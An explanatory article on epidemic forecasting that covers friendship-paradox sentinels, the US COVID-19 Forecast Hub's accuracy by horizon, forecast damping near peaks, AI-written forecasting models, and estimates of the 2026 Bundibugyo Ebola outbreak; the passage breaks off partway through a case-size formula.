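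The paradox arises because a person with four friends appears on four people's lists of friends, while a person with one friend appears on only one. Lee and Jo (2026), in *Friendship paradoxes in networks*, distinguish the average of 3.4 from the average over all the lists pooled together. In the example, the pooled lists have eight entries, four of them for the central person, so this second average is (4 × 4 + 4 × 1)/8 = 2.5. It always equals the mean number of friends plus the variance divided by the mean, here 1.6 + 1.44/1.6, so it is well above the mean when a few people have far more friends than the rest. Wang, Lizardo and Hachen (2025), in *Temporal dynamics of the friendship paradox in a smartphone communication network*, cite a 2012 survey in which Facebook users had 245 friends on average, while their friends had 359.

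A health department can therefore find well-connected people by choosing people at random, asking them to name friends, and observing the friends.

### How long the lead should be

People with many contacts have more chances of meeting someone infectious, and they are fewer steps from where the outbreak began. Suppose friends are twice as likely as randomly chosen people to have caught the disease early in an epidemic. The population will reach the friends' current infection level once the epidemic has doubled, which takes 7 days at a growth rate of 0.10 a day and 3.5 days at 0.20.

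Herrera, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Disease Surveillance on Complex Social Networks*, derived the general formula for sentinels, the people chosen for observation:

lead = ln(centrality of the sentinels / average centrality) / r

Centrality here is a score that increases with the number of a person's contacts and gives more weight to contacts who are themselves well connected. Faster epidemic growth shortens the interval, as it does with effective distance, so sentinels give the least warning when an epidemic grows fastest.

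### The Harvard study

For *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, Christakis and Fowler (2010) approached 1,300 randomly chosen students out of 6,650, and 396 agreed to take part. They asked each participant to name two or three students they knew who might also want to participate. Of the 950 students named, 425 took part. Because 77 of these were already in the random sample, and Christakis and Fowler counted them as friends, the final groups were 425 friends and 319 random students.

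Moving the 77 students probably exaggerated the difference between the groups. Others in the sample had named these students, so they were likely to be better connected than average, which left the remaining 319 less well connected than the college as a whole.

The study recorded influenza from the university health service's diagnoses between 1 September and 31 December, and from symptoms that students reported by email twice a week from 23 October. Christakis and Fowler counted a reported fever above 37.8 °C with at least two other symptoms as influenza. By the end of the year, 8% of the students had a diagnosis and 32% had reported an illness that met this definition. Diagnoses were about equally common among friends (7.5%) and random students (7.8%), so the groups differed in when they fell ill rather than how often.

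Christakis and Fowler measured the difference in timing by fitting an S-shaped curve to the cumulative diagnoses and estimating how far it had to shift for the friends. The friends' curve was 13.9 days ahead, with a 95% interval from 9.9 to 16.6 days. The lead was only 3.2 days (2.2 to 4.3) for self-reported illness.

The interval for diagnoses is probably much too narrow. The percentages imply that about 32 friends and 25 randomly chosen students were diagnosed, and the fitted standard deviation of the dates is about 23 days. With so few dates, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 6 days, so a 95% interval should run from roughly 2 to 26 days. The fit used daily values for each student, which are far from independent, and this may explain the narrow interval.

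Other results from the same method are also a reason for caution. In the preprint, Christakis and Fowler estimated that third-year students were diagnosed 67 days later than first-year students, with an interval from 61 to 73 days. In the self-reports, third-year students fell ill 7 days earlier. A real difference of 67 days would be unlikely to reverse between diagnoses and self-reports. The friends may well have caught influenza sooner, but two weeks is only one plausible value for their lead.

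The study also tested whether students could identify themselves as good sentinels. Those who rated themselves as popular were not diagnosed earlier, but each additional time that others named a student as a friend was associated with a diagnosis 5.7 days earlier. A health department would therefore do better to ask people about their friends than about their own popularity.

### What could have been seen during the outbreak

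The estimate of 13.9 days uses data from the whole autumn. Christakis and Fowler repeated the fit for each day, using only the data up to that day, to find out when the lead could first have been detected. It became statistically significant on day 16 (16 September), 46 days before the estimated peak in diagnoses.

Nobody saw this signal at the time, because recruitment began only on 23 October, day 53 of the study. Christakis and Fowler reconstructed it later from the students' health records. The evidence on day 16 was also weak, since the curves in the preprint suggest only about eight diagnoses in both groups together by then. Testing for a difference every day also makes it more likely that one will appear by chance.

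Even a genuine signal on 16 September would have suggested only that influenza was spreading through the students' contacts. That is useful to know, but it would not have shown how many people would fall ill or when, including that the peak was 46 days away.

A permanent group of volunteers would avoid late recruitment. Christakis and Fowler suggest that a city could ask perhaps a thousand people, some chosen at random and some named as friends, to report symptoms by text message. Officials could then watch for a rise in symptoms among the friends, or for the moment when the two groups' curves separate.

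### Friends as sentinels in other networks

Most later tests of the method used simulated outbreaks or tracked the spread of something other than disease. *Using Friends as Sensors to Detect Global-Scale Contagious Outbreaks* (Garcia-Herranz, Moro and colleagues, 2014), for example, applied it to hashtags on Twitter.

Herrera and colleagues simulated epidemics in three networks and used 1% of the people as sentinels. One network covered 103,425 users of free Wi-Fi in Montreal and linked those who had been at the same hotspot at the same time. Another covered 4,634 Venezuelan engineering students and linked those who took the same classes. The third was artificial and "scale-free", meaning that a few people have very many contacts. Friends gave earlier warning than random people in the Montreal and scale-free networks, but not among the Venezuelan students, most of whom had close to the average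 number of contacts, so the friendship paradox was weak.

The most connected people gave the longest warning, but its length varied greatly with R0. In the Montreal network, infections among them reached 1% about 35 days before the whole population did when R0 was 3, and 18 days before when R0 was 5. They also gave a misleading picture of the epidemic's size, since with an R0 of 3 the peak share of infectious people was 29 times as high among them as in the population. Friends of randomly chosen people gave less warning, but their lead and their peak depended less on R0.

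A larger group of friends gives a less noisy signal, but not necessarily an earlier one. *Efficient detection of contagious outbreaks in massive metropolitan encounter networks* (2014) tested the method on encounters between public transport passengers, identified from fare records. The friends' average lead depended on the structure of the network, so it stayed the same whatever the sample size.

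Friendships are also an imperfect substitute for the encounters that spread disease. *Predicting and containing epidemic risk using on-line friendship networks* found that friendship ties predicted who would catch a simulated infection much less accurately than actual encounters did. Occasional updates on who was infected improved the predictions.

### Choosing sentinels from health records

Contact data are hard to obtain, but hospitals and clinics already have records of who has had influenza. In *Optimizing COVID-19 surveillance using historical electronic health records of influenza infections*, Du, Bai and colleagues (2022) proposed monitoring people who caught influenza in many past seasons and early in each one. If these people fell ill early because they have many contacts, they should also catch a new respiratory disease early.

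Du and colleagues tested this in the same kinds of network that Herrera and colleagues used. They simulated five influenza seasons, chose the 1% of people with the highest estimated risk as sentinels, and then simulated a disease like COVID-19 with an R0 of 2.5. The table shows how many days before the whole population the sentinels reached 1% prevalence and their epidemic peak.

| Network | Early warning | Lead at the peak |
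|---|---|---|
| Montreal Wi-Fi users | 9.8 days | 13.5 days |
| Scale-free | 6.3 days | 8.9 days |
| Venezuelan students | 3.6 days | 2.7 days |

In the Montreal network, friends of random people gave 7.9 days of early warning, so the health records added about two days. Among the students, the records gave slightly less warning than friends did.

Both the past influenza seasons and the new epidemic were simulated, and the contacts stayed the same throughout. In reality, people change jobs and schools, and their contacts change again when they hear of a dangerous disease. *Optimizing sentinel surveillance in temporal network epidemiology* describes a fairer test, which uses the first three quarters of a record of contacts to choose the sentinels and the last quarter to simulate the disease.

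Incomplete records are another obstacle. Du and colleagues found that their method did not work well when only 25% of infected people sought treatment and entered the records. At Harvard, diagnoses were about a quarter as common as self-reported influenza. Real records also over-represent people who readily see a doctor, who are not necessarily those with the most contacts.

### Predicting an epidemic from a few people's contacts

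Sentinels show what is happening in part of a network. Alimohammadi, Borgs and colleagues, in *Epidemic Forecasting on Networks*, use a small part of a network to calculate the course of the whole epidemic. Their method chooses a few people at random and works backwards, asking who could have infected each of them:

1. Choose a person at random and find their contacts, then their contacts' contacts, up to a fixed number of people.
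2. For each person, draw a random recovery time. For each link, draw a random time that transmission would take.
3. Delete every link along which the infectious person would recover before passing on the disease.
4. Find the fastest remaining route from someone infected at the start. Its length is the day on which the chosen person catches the disease.
5. Repeat with other people. The share infected by a given day is the estimate for the whole population.

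Suppose Carla, who is infectious on day 0, is in contact with Ben, and Ben is in contact with Anna. Carla takes two days to infect Ben and three to recover, so Ben catches the disease on day 2. Ben takes four days to infect Anna and five to recover, so Anna catches it on day 6. If Ben recovered in three days, he would not infect Anna.

Alimohammadi and colleagues proved that, as in an opinion poll, the sample needed for a given accuracy does not grow with the population, provided that most people's surroundings in the network are limited in size. The proof does not cover a large version of the star from the friendship example, where one person is linked to everyone else. The size of the epidemic then depends heavily on what happens to the central person, whom a small random sample would probably miss.

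They tested the method on several networks, including one of 422 Copenhagen students whose phones had recorded close contacts by Bluetooth. They repeated the procedure 1,000 times, with ten starting people and up to six people explored from each, and the estimates closely followed the epidemic curve. A single estimate is less reliable than this match suggests, because with ten starting people it can only be a multiple of 10% and has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points.

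The "true" curve was also an average of 1,000 simulated epidemics, and the method received the correct transmission and recovery rates. For a new disease, a modeller would first have to estimate these rates from incomplete counts. The test therefore shows that a small sample can replace a full map of the network, but not that it can forecast real cases.

A sample can also miss the links that matter most. Chandrasekhar, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2024), in *Non-robustness of diffusion estimates on networks with measurement error*, found that omitting a tiny share of links made forecasts of a simulated epidemic's size 22% to 83% too low. In a network of travel in the American Southwest, leaving out links with five or fewer travellers lowered the forecast by 56%. A single missed link can carry the disease to a region where everyone is still susceptible, and the disease then spreads there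 without the modeller's knowledge. This can happen even when the estimate of R0 is correct.

The two results are compatible. Alimohammadi and colleagues started with 1% of people infected at random, so most people had an infection nearby and rare long-distance links mattered little. Chandrasekhar and colleagues studied outbreaks that had not yet reached most of the network, with forecast horizons of at least about a month in a population the size of California's. Missing links should therefore cause less error in a two-week forecast where the disease is already widespread.

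### Contact data in forecasts

Measured contacts can improve a forecast only if they add information that the case counts lack. The Seoul contact records barely changed the fit to the epidemic curve, while surveys of sexual partners helped to predict which groups mpox would spread in. *The network epidemiology of an Ebola epidemic* (2021) reports a similar use in Sierra Leone. With data available two months before international support began, modellers could have estimated how much transmission varied between patients and given probabilities for the eventual number of cases in each community. This result is retrospective, and it concerns the total size of local outbreaks rather than next week's cases.

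*Network Topology Matters, But Not Always* (2025) describes a more direct test. It uses smartphone data to build a weekly network of movement between Massachusetts towns, then tests whether the pattern of links improves COVID-19 forecasts a few weeks ahead, compared with using only recent cases and the total amount of movement. As the title indicates, the benefit depends on the circumstances. A test of whether contact surveys or tracing apps improve forecasts needs the same comparison.

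### Turning a lead into a forecast

When influenza among the friends runs two weeks ahead of influenza among randomly chosen students, it gives early warning. A two-week forecast gives the number of cases expected in the whole population on a future date, with an uncertainty interval. To turn the warning into a forecast, a modeller needs to know the length of the lead in advance.

Suppose 2% of friends have caught a disease so far and the modeller assumes that friends are 14 days ahead of the population. The forecast is that 2% of the population will have caught it in two weeks. If the lead is really 7 days, the population will reach 2% in one week and, at a growth rate of 0.10 a day, 4% in two, so the forecast is half the true number. Since the lead depends on the growth rate, modellers cannot simply reuse a value from one outbreak in the next.

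The modeller also needs enough cases. If 0.5% of friends fall ill in a week, a group of 425 has about two cases, and that count has a standard error of about 70% from chance alone. Reducing the error to 10% would take 100 cases, which would require 20,000 friends. Reporting delays also shorten the useful lead. If the friends' reports take a week to arrive, a 14-day lead shrinks to seven days.

Friends' cases would probably improve a forecast most around the peak. During exponential growth, cases among friends and in the population rise at the same rate, so a modeller with good population counts learns little about future growth from the friends. But friends catch the disease and become immune earlier, so their cases should start to fall earlier. That earlier fall could warn of an approaching peak, which models that extend recent growth usually miss. At Harvard, the friends had only about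 two diagnoses a week, too few to show a peak reliably. The warning would also fail if a school closure or a change in behaviour ended the growth, because cases in both groups would then fall at about the same time.

A practical way to use sentinels would be to treat their cases as a second data series and fit one model to both. *Predicting epidemic evolution on contact networks from partial observations* (2016) explains that the quality of such predictions depends on the transmission and recovery rates and on the network's structure, so the model would still need calibration. The modeller could then forecast later outbreaks with and without the sentinel data and compare the weighted interval scores. Christakis and Fowler compared the timing of the outbreak in two groups, and Du and colleagues did the same for simulated curves. Neither study forecast case counts, so neither measured how much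 sentinels would improve a two-week forecast.

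## COVID-19 in the United States, 2020–21: how far ahead forecasts held

The CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a public archive, in April 2020. By May 2022, it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Over 90 teams sent in weekly forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, which makes the archive unusually good evidence of how far ahead forecasts stay accurate. Most tests of travel networks and sentinels were retrospective, so the modellers could know how the epidemic had gone.

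### Rules, baseline and ensemble

Teams could use any method and any data. For each state and each of the next four weeks, they submitted 23 quantiles of the number of deaths. A quantile is a value that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability, so the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles are the ends of a 95% interval. The Hub asked for forecasts that allowed for any change in policy or behaviour, but most models assumed a particular course of events, which made their output closer to a scenario projection.

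The Hub's baseline predicted that counts would stay at the previous week's level, with intervals based on past week-to-week changes.

The Hub also combined the submitted forecasts into an ensemble, one quantile at a time. At first it averaged them, but from late July 2020 it took the median, which one faulty model can affect much less. If five models' central forecasts for a state are 80, 90, 100, 110 and 900 deaths, the average is 256 and the median is 100. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues compared the two methods for a similar hub covering 32 countries in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*. For deaths one week ahead, the averaged forecasts scored 81% worse than the baseline, and the medians scored 39% better.

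### Forecasts of deaths

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, evaluated 28 models over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. The table shows seven of them. The relative WIS is a model's weighted interval score divided by the baseline's, adjusted because not all teams forecast the same weeks and states. All figures are averages over horizons of one to four weeks.

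| Model | Type | Relative WIS | Coverage, 95% intervals | Coverage, 50% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | Median of the teams' forecasts | 0.61 | 90% | 53% |
| UMass-MechBayes | Compartmental | 0.63 | 93% | 56% |
| Karlen-pypm | Compartmental | 0.64 | 86% | 47% |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | Metapopulation | 0.77 | 71% | 37% |
| CMU-TimeSeries | Statistical | 0.78 | 77% | 42% |
| Hub baseline | Latest count | 1.00 | 88% | 51% |
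| UCLA-SuEIR | Compartmental | 1.37 | 31% | 9% |

The ensemble had the best score, but *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) puts its advantage over the best single model at only 1% for April 2020 to November 2021. However, nobody knew in advance which model would be best, and a health department that has to choose one forecast needs it to be reliable. The ensemble made the single best forecast less often than any other model, but it was the only one to rank in the top half more than three quarters of the time and the only one to beat the baseline in every location.

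Cramer and colleagues also report how accuracy changed with the horizon.

| | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Average WIS, baseline | 35.8 | 70.1 |
| Lowest average WIS of any model | 24.9 | 39.9 |
| Number of models better than the baseline | 11 | 19 |

The lowest error score rose by 60% from one to four weeks ahead, while the score of the baseline, which repeats the latest count, nearly doubled. The forecasts were therefore less accurate at four weeks but more useful relative to the baseline. Most models' coverage changed little over these four weeks. Two teams also forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state. Their scores were 2.9 to 4 times as high as at one week, mainly because the teams underestimated how much deaths could rise.

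Forecasts were less accurate than these averages during some periods. They were generally too low while deaths were rising and too high while deaths were falling. In some severe waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell inside the ensemble's 95% intervals. In Louisiana and Michigan, at least 95% did, but the intervals were very wide. Cramer and colleagues chose these waves in retrospect, and they warn against judging models by turning points alone, because a model that predicted a reversal every week would score well.

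### Forecasts of cases

Case forecasts were much less reliable. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million of them from July 2020 to December 2021. Only seven models beat the baseline for states. No team's 50% intervals covered more than 36% of outcomes, and some teams' 95% intervals covered as few as 23%. Scores and coverage were both worse four weeks ahead than one week ahead.

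The forecasts failed most often while cases were growing. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% in the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, the ensemble's coverage was below 50% even one week ahead. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. It published the last set as Omicron was spreading, and in most locations the case count fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

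Lopez and colleagues used estimates of R to divide each state's epidemic into periods of growth, peak, decline and low point. Teams predicted an increase most often for weeks that turned out to be peaks. During growth and decline, the baseline, which predicts no change, beat most teams because its wide intervals included more of the outcomes. The teams often predicted the right direction but were too confident about the speed of change.

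LNQ-ens1 made the best forecasts of case counts. It combined three machine-learning models, using weights its team set by hand every week. Its 95% intervals covered at least 90% of outcomes at the national, state and county levels. But the team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, so its record excludes two of the three periods in which the other models did worst.

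### Why deaths were easier to forecast

People who die of COVID-19 typically do so weeks after testing positive, so recent case counts help predict future deaths. Suppose 1% of people with reported cases die, half of them two weeks after the report and half after four weeks. The deaths two weeks from now will then all be among people whose cases the health department has already counted.

Deaths three weeks from now depend only partly on next week's cases, so an error in the case forecast affects only part of the death forecast. Suppose a state had 10,000 cases last week and 15,000 this week, and the modeller forecasts 22,500 for next week. If cases stay at 15,000 instead, the case forecast is 50% too high, but the corresponding forecast of deaths in three weeks is only 30% too high, at 163 instead of 125. Cases already reported give an early signal of deaths, and ordinary health data contain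 no comparable signal for cases.

In the European hub, too, forecasts held up further ahead for deaths than for cases. Between March 2021 and March 2022, the relative WIS of its ensemble for cases rose from 0.62 at one week to 0.90 at four, so most of its advantage over the baseline disappeared. For deaths, it rose only from 0.69 to 0.76. The 95% intervals for deaths had about the right coverage at every horizon, while those for cases did only at one week. Sherratt and colleagues left out forecasts made around counts that officials later revised by more than 5%, so someone using the forecasts at the time would have had somewhat worse results.

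They suggest two further reasons: death records have fewer errors and corrections than case records, and rising vaccination changed the trend in deaths gradually. They advise giving more weight to death forecasts than to case forecasts beyond two weeks. But a forecast of deaths is less useful for deciding when to act, because most of the infections that cause them have already happened.

### Forecast hubs for seasonal respiratory diseases

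Hubs now also forecast influenza and other respiratory diseases, and turning points are still the main difficulty. During the 2024–25 season, a German hub forecast visits to general practitioners and hospital admissions with severe respiratory infections. Schienle (2026), in *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season*, reports that the forecast intervals generally had good coverage and that most models beat simple benchmarks. But many forecast curves were too flat and turned too early. For example, some turned down in late January, but severe infections peaked in mid-February. The ensemble was among the best forecasts but did not consistently beat individual models.

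The German hub had at most eight models to combine. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* (Funk, 2026) uses the European COVID-19 forecasts to study how many models an ensemble needs. Adding models made the ensemble more accurate and more stable, while selecting the models with the best past scores brought no particular advantage. An organiser would therefore gain more by recruiting teams than by excluding weak ones, at least until the ensemble reaches a moderate size.

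The CDC's ensemble ranked 7th of 39 models for hospital admissions in the American influenza hub in 2025–26, according to the agency's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026). It beat the baseline in every state, but its 50% and 95% intervals missed both the rise in late December, when weekly admissions passed 40,000, and the fall in mid-January.

The CDC also publishes an outlook months before the season. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports that the combined peak fell within the range given in August 2025, but the individual diseases did not follow the experts' expectations. The outlook would therefore have been safer for planning a hospital's total number of beds than for deciding when to order influenza drugs.

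### Which models and data did best

Compartmental models rank both near the top and at the bottom of the table of death forecasts, so the type of model did not determine its accuracy. Models that mostly extended recent trends were also among the best. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that statistical models generally forecast influenza-like illness better than compartmental and machine-learning models did, but found no consistent difference in the more recent seasons of hospital forecasts.

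The best individual models in the COVID-19 hub's 2024–25 season included a renewal model as well as two statistical ones, an autoregressive model and a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. A renewal model has an advantage when its user can say how R is likely to change. *Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes* (Funk, 2026) tested models for mpox in which R falls along an S-shaped curve, because the men with the most partners become immune first. These models consistently outperformed the alternatives, including random walks, on simulated epidemics and on case counts from five cities. They use the fact that a few people in the network have very many contacts, without measuring any individual links.

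Travel data were less clearly helpful. Nine of the 28 models of COVID-19 deaths used data on people's movements. One of them, a version of GLEAM, the global travel model from the 2009 influenza pandemic, scored 23% better than the baseline. Both compartmental models near the top of the table scored better than GLEAM. This does not prove that travel data were useless, because the Hub had no version of GLEAM without travel data for comparison, and the models differed in many other ways. Of the seven most accurate individual models, four used data other than counts of cases, admissions and deaths. Cramer and colleagues conclude that extra data did not guarantee an accurate forecast.

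Lopez and colleagues cite a direct comparison in which adding data from internet searches, medical insurance claims and online surveys modestly improved case forecasts. They describe the results for wastewater as mixed. Several estimates of movement and mask-wearing ended in early 2022, so a model that relied on them would have needed refitting during the pandemic.

More frequent counts may not improve forecasts much either. Nouvellet (2026), in *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data*, estimated daily cases in 13 states from their weekly totals. Forecasts based on these estimates were as accurate as forecasts based on the true daily counts. A health department that switches from daily to weekly reports may therefore lose little forecast accuracy.

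### Why forecasts fail after a few weeks

Simulations by Melikechi and colleagues showed that data from before a peak determine a model's parameters poorly. Suppose one modeller fits β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2 to an early epidemic and another fits β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1. Both models predict growth of about 10% a day at first. Once a fifth of the population has been infected, the first predicts 4% a day and the second 6%. If these rates stayed the same, the forecasts would differ by about 15% after a week and 75% after four weeks. Forecasts in Hubei were also poor shortly before the peak.

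Better parameters would not be enough, because when a wave peaks depends on more than the susceptible population. People take precautions when hospitals fill up and drop them when cases fall. Only seven of the 28 models of deaths, and three of the 26 models of cases, explicitly assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period. A forecast can also be wrong partly because people believed it, as when a state predicts full hospitals and people stay at home as a result. New variants and changing seasons also alter transmission, and modellers often learn by how much only after the change has begun.

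The error from an unexpected change in transmission compounds with each generation of infections. The serial interval of COVID-19 is typically less than a week. If, for simplicity, a generation takes exactly one week and R falls by a quarter just after the forecast is made, the forecast will be 33% too high after one week, 78% too high after two, and more than three times the true number after four. This is why Sherratt and colleagues consider case forecasts beyond two weeks valid only if transmission and the share of cases detected stay stable.

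Some epidemics may also be harder to forecast than others, regardless of the model. AMJ's *Infectious Disease Forecastability and Forecasts* describes a measure of how regular a series of counts is. For influenza admissions in California, this measure ranged from 19.5% in 2021–22 to 41.6% in 2017–18. A model can therefore score worse than it did the year before because the epidemic was harder to forecast.

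### The case for longer horizons

A more optimistic view is that the limit of a few weeks reflects the data and models of 2020 and 2021. Deaths were predictable further ahead than cases because modellers had an earlier signal for them, so an equally good signal for cases should extend case forecasts too. Lopez and colleagues recommend using dates of infection or first symptoms instead of dates of report, so that modellers can see changes in transmission sooner. They also found that the quality of many teams' forecasts was similar in neighbouring states. This may mean that the models had not made full use of geography, or that neighbouring states reached turning points at about the same time and all the models missed them.

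Cleaner data would probably not have fixed the case forecasts. When Lopez and colleagues left out weeks with revised counts or obvious outliers, their results hardly changed. The forecasts more likely failed because of changes in transmission that had not yet shown up in the counts than because of errors in the counts. An earlier signal could help with changes that have already happened, but not future ones, so a signal that shows infections a week sooner would extend the useful horizon by about a week at most.

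### Damping forecasts near peaks

Statistical models often extend growth past the peak because nothing in them represents the shrinking number of susceptible people. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, add this effect to an existing forecast with a single parameter, θ. They call the method epimodulation:

new forecast = original forecast × e^(−θ × cumulative forecast)

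The cumulative forecast at each horizon is the sum of the original forecasts up to that horizon. It grows as the horizon gets longer, so the method reduces distant forecasts more than near ones.

| Week | Original forecast | θ = 0.0001 | θ = 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 905 | 819 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 1,168 | 910 |
| 3 | 2,250 | 1,399 | 870 |
| 4 | 3,375 | 1,498 | 665 |

The smaller θ slows growth, while the larger one makes admissions peak in the second week. The modeller chooses the θ that would have made earlier forecasts most accurate.

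Gibson and colleagues tested the method on three statistical models, using US hospital admissions for COVID-19 from 2020 to 2023 and influenza from 2022 to 2023. The table shows the range of reductions in average error.

| | All forecasts | Largest wave | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 8% to 13% | 19% to 23% | −2% to 6% | 11% to 15% |
| Influenza | 18% to 23% | 24% to 28% | 8% to 16% | 21% to 27% |

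The largest improvement in the 2025 paper's results for these waves is 28%, much lower than the improvement of up to 55% during peaks reported in a press release on PreventionWeb. Epimodulation improved forecasts less when they were already good. It lowered the weighted interval score of the COVID-19 Hub's ensemble by 5.2% overall and by 10.0% before and during peaks.

The method improved forecasts most at four weeks, the longer end of the usual horizon. It would help less with a new disease. In a simulated epidemic with two waves, the best θ was zero until growth in the first wave began to slow, so the method did nothing before then. Because it can only lower a forecast, it also can't correct the Hub's other main error, forecasts that were too low while the epidemic was growing.

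### Uneven transmission and wider intervals

Forecast intervals can be too narrow when a model assumes that everyone spreads the disease about equally. If 100 infectious people infect an average of 1.5 others each, the expected total is 150 new infections. Under a Poisson distribution, the variance of that total is also 150, which gives a 95% interval of about 126 to 174.

In reality, a few people often cause most infections. Modellers usually represent this with a negative binomial distribution, in which the variance of the number of people whom one person infects is

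R + R²/k

The dispersion parameter k is smaller when transmission is more uneven. If k is 0.1, the variance is 1.5 + 22.5 = 24 per person, or 2,400 for all 100 people. The 95% interval is then about 54 to 246, four times as wide as it would be if the variance were only 1.5 per person.

Uneven transmission also makes estimates of R less precise. With 50 cases in the window, this degree of unevenness raises the standard error from about 14% to 57%. Uneven transmission is probably one reason the intervals of Bhatia and colleagues' Ebola forecasts were too narrow.

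Superspreading matters less in a large epidemic because the differences between individuals average out. With 10,000 infectious people, the 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.6% under the Poisson distribution and 6.4% under the negative binomial. Case forecasts for large American states were often wrong by far more than that, so superspreading can't be the main reason their intervals failed. The error from irregular reporting doesn't shrink as case counts grow. If a state postpones a tenth of its reports, the count is 10% too low whether there are a hundred cases or a hundred thousand.

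Allowing for this extra variation makes the intervals better reflect the uncertainty in the forecast, but it doesn't make the central forecast more accurate or help a health department predict when the peak will come.

### Forecasting models written by AI

AI systems can now write forecasting models. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which uses a large language model, an AI system that produces text and computer code, to write a forecasting program. ERA runs the program on past data, scores it, and prompts the language model to improve it. It keeps many versions and explores the promising ones further, so it can return to an earlier version when a series of changes stops helping. Researchers can give it summaries of published methods or ask it to combine two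 of them.

Aygün and colleagues tested ERA on COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season. For each forecasting period, ERA developed and selected a model using the previous six weeks. Its average WIS was 26, compared with 29 for the COVID-19 hub's ensemble, an improvement of about 11%.

This test was retrospective, however, and the improvement came almost entirely from better data. Hospitals correct their counts for weeks after first publishing them. If a state reported 60 admissions in late December and later corrected the number to 100, the hub's teams would have had to start their forecasts from 60, while ERA's models, which used data available in May 2025, would have started from 100.

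In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) measured how much data revisions mattered by grouping forecasts according to how much the latest count later changed.

| Later change in the latest count | ERA's WIS divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |

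Where corrections hardly changed the count, ERA and the ensemble were equally accurate. The nine state-weeks with the largest corrections, out of 1,430, accounted for 20% of ERA's total advantage. As Bracher and Funk acknowledge, matching the ensemble was still impressive, since few human teams manage it.

In the 2025–26 season, Google submitted forecasts in real time, so its models had the same data as everyone else's. They ranked first for all three diseases they covered. By then, Google was combining several AI-written models instead of choosing one. This result does not have the flaw of the earlier test, and it shows that AI can write forecasting models that beat those of expert teams, though Bracher and Funk caution that rankings can change markedly from one season to the next.

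The COVID-19 hub asks for forecasts of the current week and the three after it, so Google placed first there for greater accuracy within the usual horizon. Testing whether its models can forecast further ahead would require longer-range forecasts, submitted before the outcomes are known.

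## Ebola in Central Africa, 2026: projections and what followed

On 5 May 2026, the WHO received an alert about an unknown and often fatal illness in Mongbwalu, in the Ituri province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Laboratory tests identified Bundibugyo virus, one of the viruses that cause Ebola disease, and on 15 May Congo and Uganda declared outbreaks. The virus had caused only two known outbreaks before, in Uganda in 2007 and in Congo in 2012, with 169 cases in total. It has no approved vaccine or drug. In a CDC analysis, *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026) estimated that the virus had passed from an animal to a person around February, so it had probably been spreading for about three months before anyone identified it.

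The table shows laboratory-confirmed cases and deaths in Congo. The 2 June count comes from the CDC and the mid-June figures from Epistorm. The July figures come from CNA's *Over 1,000 deaths recorded in Ebola outbreak in DRC, Uganda* (2026), and the August figures from WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) and ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026). The October figures come from Pačes and Liegertová (2026), and the November figures from Davis (2026), *Reviewing a Harrowing Year for Outbreaks That Included Ebola, Avian Influenza, Measles*.

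| Date | Confirmed cases | Confirmed deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | 363 | 62 |
| 13 June | 782 | 181 |
| 22 July | 2,473 | 999 |
| 12 August | 4,665 | 2,184 |
| 22 August | 5,514 | 2,642 |
| 19 October | 9,637 | 4,646 |
| 19 November | 11,613 | about 5,700 |

The jump between July and mid-August is partly an artefact. The total rose by 2,192 in three weeks, but the highest weekly count up to then was 579, so officials probably added several hundred cases from earlier weeks. Congo confirmed about 500 new cases a week from late August to mid-October, and about 450 a week in the following month. A steady number of new cases means R is close to 1, unless limited testing capacity was holding the count steady.

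### Estimating the uncounted cases

By 20 May, Congo had reported 516 suspected cases and 131 suspected deaths, but laboratories had confirmed very few of them. Modellers could not fit a growth rate to such data, so they began by estimating how large the outbreak already was. McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus*, did this in two ways. One uses travel, as the estimate from tourists in Mexico had done in 2009:

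cases = cases detected abroad / (daily probability of travel × days during which a case can be detected)

Border posts recorded about 1,871 people a day entering Uganda from Ituri, which has 4.4 million inhabitants, so a resident had a 0.043% chance of crossing on a given day. If a case is detectable for 15 days, the chance that it is detected in Uganda is 0.64%. Health workers had found two cases there, which implies about 313 cases in total (2/0.0064).

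The other method starts from deaths:

cases = deaths × (1 + r/b)^a / fatality ratio

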